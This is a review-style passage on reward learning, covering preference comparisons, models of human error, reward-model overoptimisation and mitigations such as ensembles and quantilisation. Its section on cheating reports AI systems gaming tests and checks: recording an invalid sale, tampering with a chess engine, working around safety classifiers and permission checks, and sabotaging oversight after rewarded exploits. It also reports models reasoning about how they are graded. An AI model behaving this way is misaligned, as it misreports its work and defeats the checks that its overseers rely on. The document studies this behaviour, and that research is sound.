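D-REX also uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show that, given three runs, D-REX puts the middle run's reward halfway between the other two, whether that run had 1% noise or 50%. They found that performance usually falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and fitted the reward to that curve. On three simulated robots, their agents improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192% on average, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. They also taught a real robot a table-tennis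 stroke that returned the ball 32% faster than the user's demonstration, with 40% more topspin.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that adding noise may not steadily worsen performance in more complex tasks. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for optimising a fixed reward, which can fail when the agent reaches states missing from the demonstrations. Its own method estimates the skill of different demonstrators in a mixed group.

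### Judging the agent's own behaviour

In Christiano and colleagues' system, which taught the simulated robot to do a backflip, people keep comparing clips of the agent's behaviour as it learns. This lets them correct the reward in states that no demonstrator reached. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. T-REX's fixed reward for *Pong* also favoured long games without a clear winner.

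On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons of clips per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made learning easier because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

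The same thing happened with human judges in *Enduro*, a driving game in which random exploration rarely gets the car past its rivals. The judges preferred clips in which the car made progress towards passing another, and the agent trained on their preferences outscored one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own points. But in *Q\*bert*, the agent did not learn to finish the first level from human comparisons, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

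The agent learned the backflip from 900 comparisons and no demonstration. It is therefore limited by how well people can tell better behaviour from worse, not by how well they can perform the task.

That limit can still be tight. If judges can't tell which of two clips is better, they pick each about half the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices best when the two clips have equal scores. The agent then earns no more reward for the better behaviour. If judges consistently pick the worse clip, the agent learns the worse behaviour.

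### Modelling human error

A learner that knew how people go wrong might not need rankings or extra judgements. It could infer people's aims from their ordinary behaviour by correcting for their mistakes. Ambitious value learning depends on something like this knowledge of human error.

Paul Christiano isolates the difficulty in the *easy goal inference problem*, where a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, but still has to work out what the person wants. A more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, but here a perfectly accurate model of the person only allows perfect mimicry. To outperform the person, the learner needs a model of their errors, which specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano thinks such a model is no easier to write than a complete model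 of human behaviour.

In narrow tasks such as driving between two places, people act fairly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is good enough. Christiano doubts this will hold for designing a city or running a company.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into actions, including all the person's biases. Someone who always walks straight to the goal in the grid could be any of these people:

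| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the goal | Chooses the best actions |
| To avoid the goal | Chooses the worst actions |
| Nothing | Walks to the goal regardless |
| To make exactly these moves | Takes whichever action is rewarded most at once |

All four explanations predict the same moves. Observing the person in more environments does not help tell them apart, because a person who hates the goal and always plans as badly as possible would walk to it in every maze. More environments do help when the demonstrator is known to be optimal. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. For any policy an agent adopts, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the agent's regret is at least half the largest possible.

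Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Changing "wants the goal and plans well" to "hates the goal and plans badly" takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. Any explanation also has to reproduce the person's whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for that policy. The explanation that the person wants exactly these moves is one of the simplest, because it adds only a few instructions to that program.

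An explanation that people would find reasonable probably needs more detail. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but present this as a conjecture. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

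People often agree when they infer each other's aims, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake that do not come from observation alone. The other approaches rely on such assumptions too. Choosing a clip is also behaviour, so someone who always picked the worse one would produce the same data as someone with the opposite preference. Known signs, rankings and judgements work because researchers assume that these reveal what people want more reliably than people's performance does.

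### How accurate the error model has to be

Researchers usually assume that people choose better actions more often. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites Skalse and Abate's 2022 result that, even with unlimited data, this assumption leads to the right behaviour only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. The demonstrator who always makes the detour does not meet this condition.

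In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions are continuous, a model that is almost exactly right about a person's choices in every state can still, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong reward. But their proof makes the person differ from the model at precisely the actions in the recorded data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

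They also prove a more encouraging result. If D is the average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, then

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ 2D / c

The constant c measures how sharply action probabilities respond to the reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound, provided that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises doesn't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to switch from vanilla to chocolate, making chocolate even more rewarding should not make them switch back.

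Some simple navigation tasks break this condition. However, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the learned reward in experiments by Hong and colleagues, which included data from people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data would identify the true reward if the human model were right, but demonstrations from a single environment often do not identify it. A small error in the reward's parameters can also cause a large loss in an unfavourable new environment.

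Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict the reward directly from new behaviour, using examples of behaviour for which they already know the reward, so they don't have to write an error model. In the grid, an experimenter could ask the demonstrator to walk to several known goals. If the demonstrator avoids the same open cell every time, the network can learn that the detour is not evidence about the goal.

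The method came close to the highest possible score on an earlier benchmark for learning from flawed behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred the reward about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. But the method only works if people make the same kinds of mistakes in the new tasks as in the training examples, and if the true rewards for those examples are known. This makes it hard to apply to the aims that people find hardest to state.

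### Rewards from rules and checkers

None of these difficulties arises when the rules of a task supply the reward, as in Go, where the rules determine who has won. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The program started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

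Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to copy the moves of human experts. This network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. This is much better evidence of superhuman performance than the Atari results, but the reward did not come from human behaviour. The result therefore shows what an agent can do with a correct reward, but not that such a reward can be learned from people's behaviour alone.

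Language models can learn from similar rewards when a program can check their work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the correctness of an answer, the share of software tests passed and the validity of a proof as examples. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the company DeepSeek trained its model R1 with one reward for a correct final answer and another for output in the required format. Neither reward scored the reasoning, so the model could use methods that no person had demonstrated.

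How far a model can surpass people depends partly on what checks its answers. A program that compares them with an answer key can only score problems that someone has already solved, while a proof checker can also accept a proof of something nobody has proved before.

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the systems went beyond the people whose writing they learned from. But the proofs alone don't show how developers trained the systems or how much reward-based training contributed. Language models normally learn to imitate a vast amount of human text before any reinforcement learning begins, and a system can also make many attempts at a problem and keep the one that works.

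### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a checker gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose the starting model solves each of two test problems on 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

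| | One attempt per problem | 100 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but given enough attempts, the starting model solves more of the test. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in real models. The starting models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank as training went on. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. However, training a model to copy a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

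*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason for the limit. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same reward, so the model can't learn which ones came closest. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has less than a 0.1% chance of getting any reward in eight attempts. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can overcome this. It proposes that training has added an ability if the trained model can solve problems that the starting model can't, given the same large number of attempts.

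*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares the rival explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain from RL to "a few decisions the base model would not make". Earlier studies it reviews found that base models can already check their work and go back to correct mistakes.

Reinforcement learning can produce new skills as well as sharpen existing ones, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play. The evidence that it only sharpens existing skills in language models is limited to particular training methods and a limited number of attempts.

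The distinction also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time, with no chance to correct a mistake. It completes the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the proof in about 8% of attempts. Training has then made the proof achievable in practice, even though the starting model could already do each step.

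## How much optimisation can a learned reward bear?

A learned reward is only an estimate, unlike the rules of Go, and it is least reliable where there is little training data. To find out when optimising it stops helping, researchers choose a task whose true reward they know, hide that reward from the agent, and track both the learned and true rewards during training.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

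*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the scores of nine games as the true reward. The agents never saw the scores and learned instead from an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with more points. The reward model and the agent normally trained together, as in Christiano and colleagues' system.

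The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

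### Finding the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised before this happens. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true or "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They optimised against these smaller models using *best-of-n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

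They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred. If the starting policy's average gold reward is 0, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and that curve correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

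The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it gives these gains:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Choosing from ten answers gives 72% of the largest possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 is slightly worse than choosing from 100. The decline is slow because each further increase in optimisation takes many more answers.

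Reinforcement learning can overshoot more easily. Its gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.5 when d is 7.4 and is back to 0 when d is 20. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the curve holds that far, training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would erase the entire gain.

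These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest learned reward out of ten was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward was higher than the sponge's.

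Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times gave no improvement. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

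Independent, normally distributed errors don't make the outcome worse, so they could not have produced these peaks. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from its training data. Their experiment leaves out any error that arises when people's judgements don't match what they want.

### Direct methods and newer models

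DPO can also overoptimise, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarising Reddit posts, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. All three methods overoptimised. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. Many runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods.

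Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B a probability of 10% each, and people prefer A. Training can fit this preference better by lowering A to 4% and B to 1%, which makes A four times as likely as B. But this moves 15% of the probability to other answers, which people may never have judged.

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 language models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges. At each step the policy wrote new pairs of stories, a judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy. A fixed judge with 32 billion parameters provided the gold ratings. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on stories written by people, but judges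 that answered at once produced policies with higher gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end. When the judge was the same model with no training as a judge, the policy finished at 542. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Policy size mattered, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier: the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end, at about step 460.

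The gold judge may also have overrated some policies. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When a different model compared the two kinds of policy, those trained by quick judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half. So although scores from the gold judge clearly decline, it is less clear which policies people would prefer.

How much further can an agent go with more data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

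gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however the comparisons are used, including in DPO. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. Even if every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

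This model is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any others, whereas real reward models generalise. But real reward models showed a similar pattern when Aouad and colleagues trained them on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M). Growth with log M fitted almost as well, and growth in proportion to M fitted badly. On either of the better fits, the useful KL budget grows very slowly with the amount of data.

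### Cheating in current models

A test used as a reward in programming or mathematics is also only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model may pass it without doing the task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where a model can do this, including a sales assistant that can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every model they tested did so at least sometimes in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and two Claude models least often.

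They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of cheating rose in all four, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. Averaged over the models, it rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before this training.

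Experiments with known training data make the cause of cheating clearer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models and then trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment that allowed cheating. On a different set of programming problems, one 7-billion-parameter model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate increased after each stage, so copying examples during fine-tuning contributed as well as reinforcement learning.

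The consequences can go beyond wrong answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite 2025 studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding such exploits made models more likely to sabotage code and oversight, deceive people, and pretend to share their developers' aims.

Reported rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rates are much higher on impossible tasks. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36%.

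*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates for two sets of impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Task | Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
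| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that harder tasks generally led to more cheating, and that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In games where models kept a memory between rounds, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again.

Models seem to be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases from ordinary use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal.

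Low failure rates in tests are weaker evidence of reliability if a model can tell it is being graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded, and OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Most of this evidence concerns hand-written tests rather than rewards learned from people. In tasks that no program can check, the signs of overoptimisation are usually stylistic. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a small model to write stories for a language-model judge. The model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and some of the stories contained stray symbols. A method that compared stories in pairs and ordered the training by difficulty lowered the score to 7.5, so a better-designed reward can prevent some of the damage.

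### Fresh judgements

A developer can guard against overoptimisation by collecting new data on the agent's current behaviour, or by keeping that behaviour close to what the reward model was trained on. Collecting new data lets the agent's behaviour change more, and people can mark down anything the reward model overrates. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When people kept providing comparisons during training, performance sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, but performance then recovered.

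Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides a run into k equal parts and trains an equally good reward model for each, the expected result is

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, one run to a distance of 7.4 gains 1.5, while four runs of a quarter that length gain 3.5 in total. The four-run total is optimistic, because later answers may be harder to judge and later improvements harder to find. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation, but each round added less than the one before.

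The main drawback of fresh comparisons is that they take people's time, and people also make mistakes. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, comparisons made by people worked clearly worse than those made by the program in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. The judges had tried to encourage promising moves, and the agent got stuck repeating them. Fresh comparisons also can't correct a mistake that the judges don't notice.

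### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would have. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail when the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

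A strong penalty also prevents real improvement. Raychev and colleagues varied β, the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy's gold rating peaked at 357 with β = 0.1 and at 1,122 with β = 0.002, the weakest setting they tried.

Aouad and colleagues' limit applies even when the learned reward is perfect. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). A KL budget of 2 therefore allows a gain of up to 2σ, while a gain of 4σ requires a budget of at least 8, and a gain of 10σ at least 50. A developer who sets a tight budget because the reward might be wrong gives up the larger gains even if the reward turns out to be right.

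Early stopping takes less work, since the developer only has to save the policy at intervals and keep the best version. But the learned reward keeps rising after the policy's actual quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure of quality to choose by. The peak is also hard to predict. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, it came anywhere between about step 130 and the end of training, depending partly on the size of the policy, so no single stopping time would have suited every policy.

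### Ensembles and pessimism

Reward models trained separately on the same comparisons tend to give similar scores to familiar answers but may give different scores to strange ones. Suppose three of them score an ordinary answer 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and a strange one 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. An agent that maximises the average score chooses the strange answer, 0.90 against 0.85, while an agent that maximises the lowest score chooses the ordinary one, 0.80 against 0.2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical way to account for a reward model's uncertainty.

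Some theory supports this pessimism. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data covers the relevant behaviour well enough. In experiments, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members share. For example, if the comparisons favour long answers, every model trained on them may overrate length.

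Using an ensemble this way takes extra computation and can make the agent miss discoveries. The strange answer might really be worth 1.6, and a pessimistic agent would still reject it. Disagreement shows that the reward models are uncertain, but it doesn't distinguish an exploit from an improvement that nobody has seen. In principle, people can use an ensemble to find the answers that most need judging, but Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips this way worked no better than choosing them at random.

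### Choosing among the best ordinary actions

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely any action can become. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. The agent ranks them by learned reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with more common actions more likely. Since the agent chooses from a fraction q of the distribution, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. It follows that

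expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q

for any harm that is never negative. The bound holds however wrong the learned reward is, and the developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose the actions' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one harmful action, which people take one time in 10,000, has the highest learned reward.

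| Fraction kept | Average value if all scores are right | Chance of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in the fraction of actions the agent keeps adds less to the possible value than the last and makes the harmful action ten times as likely. An agent that keeps the top 10% is fairly safe, but it mostly works like a person on a good day. The agent could not discover an action that people never take, because that action's probability stays at zero.

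Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, because choosing from n answers can make any given answer at most n times as likely. This may partly explain why overoptimisation set in so gradually in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments.

The guarantee weakens quickly if an agent quantilises each step separately. Over ten steps, keeping the top tenth each time can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose among whole plans, which would require a good model of the plans people ordinarily make. The bound is also useful only if ordinary behaviour rarely does serious harm.

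### Rewards that adapt

In their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton recommend the opposite of holding an agent close to human data. They expect agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measured outcomes, not from people's advance judgements of an action. For example, an agent helping someone learn Spanish could use the person's exam results as its reward.

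Silver and Sutton would adjust such a reward as users respond, rather than fix it in advance. The agent would optimise measured outcomes, while a second process used users' reports of their satisfaction to change which outcomes counted and by how much, with the aim of increasing that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that a little human data could then guide a great deal of independent learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises their other safety arguments. Agents in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and slow processes such as medical studies would limit the pace of change.

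The proposal does address a limit of human comparisons. A judge may reject a strange method that works, while measuring the outcome can show its success. Exam results also contain information that the user didn't supply, so Aouad and colleagues' limit on what can be learned from comparisons does not apply to exam results.

Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may come from agents of this kind. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make such agents safe. An agent that learns to maximise people's approval may find that deceiving or manipulating them is an effective way to get it.

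If the Spanish tutor is rewarded for the exam result, it may drill past papers and neglect conversation. A dissatisfied user can correct the reward so that it also counts conversation. But the user's satisfaction is also only a proxy for learning Spanish. A tutor that praises every sentence may please the user more than one that points out mistakes, and the second process would then adjust the reward to favour praise.

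Ibarz and colleagues' results partly support Silver and Sutton, because live feedback removed the loopholes that ruined training on a frozen reward. But in Atari, the loopholes were visible in short clips, the agent had no way to influence its judges, and a lost game did no harm. All of these conditions might fail for a capable agent working among people. Adapting the reward is probably better than freezing it when people can see mistakes and undo them. But adapting it does not resolve Byrnes's objection, which concerns agents that can influence the feedback or do irreversible damage before anyone corrects them.
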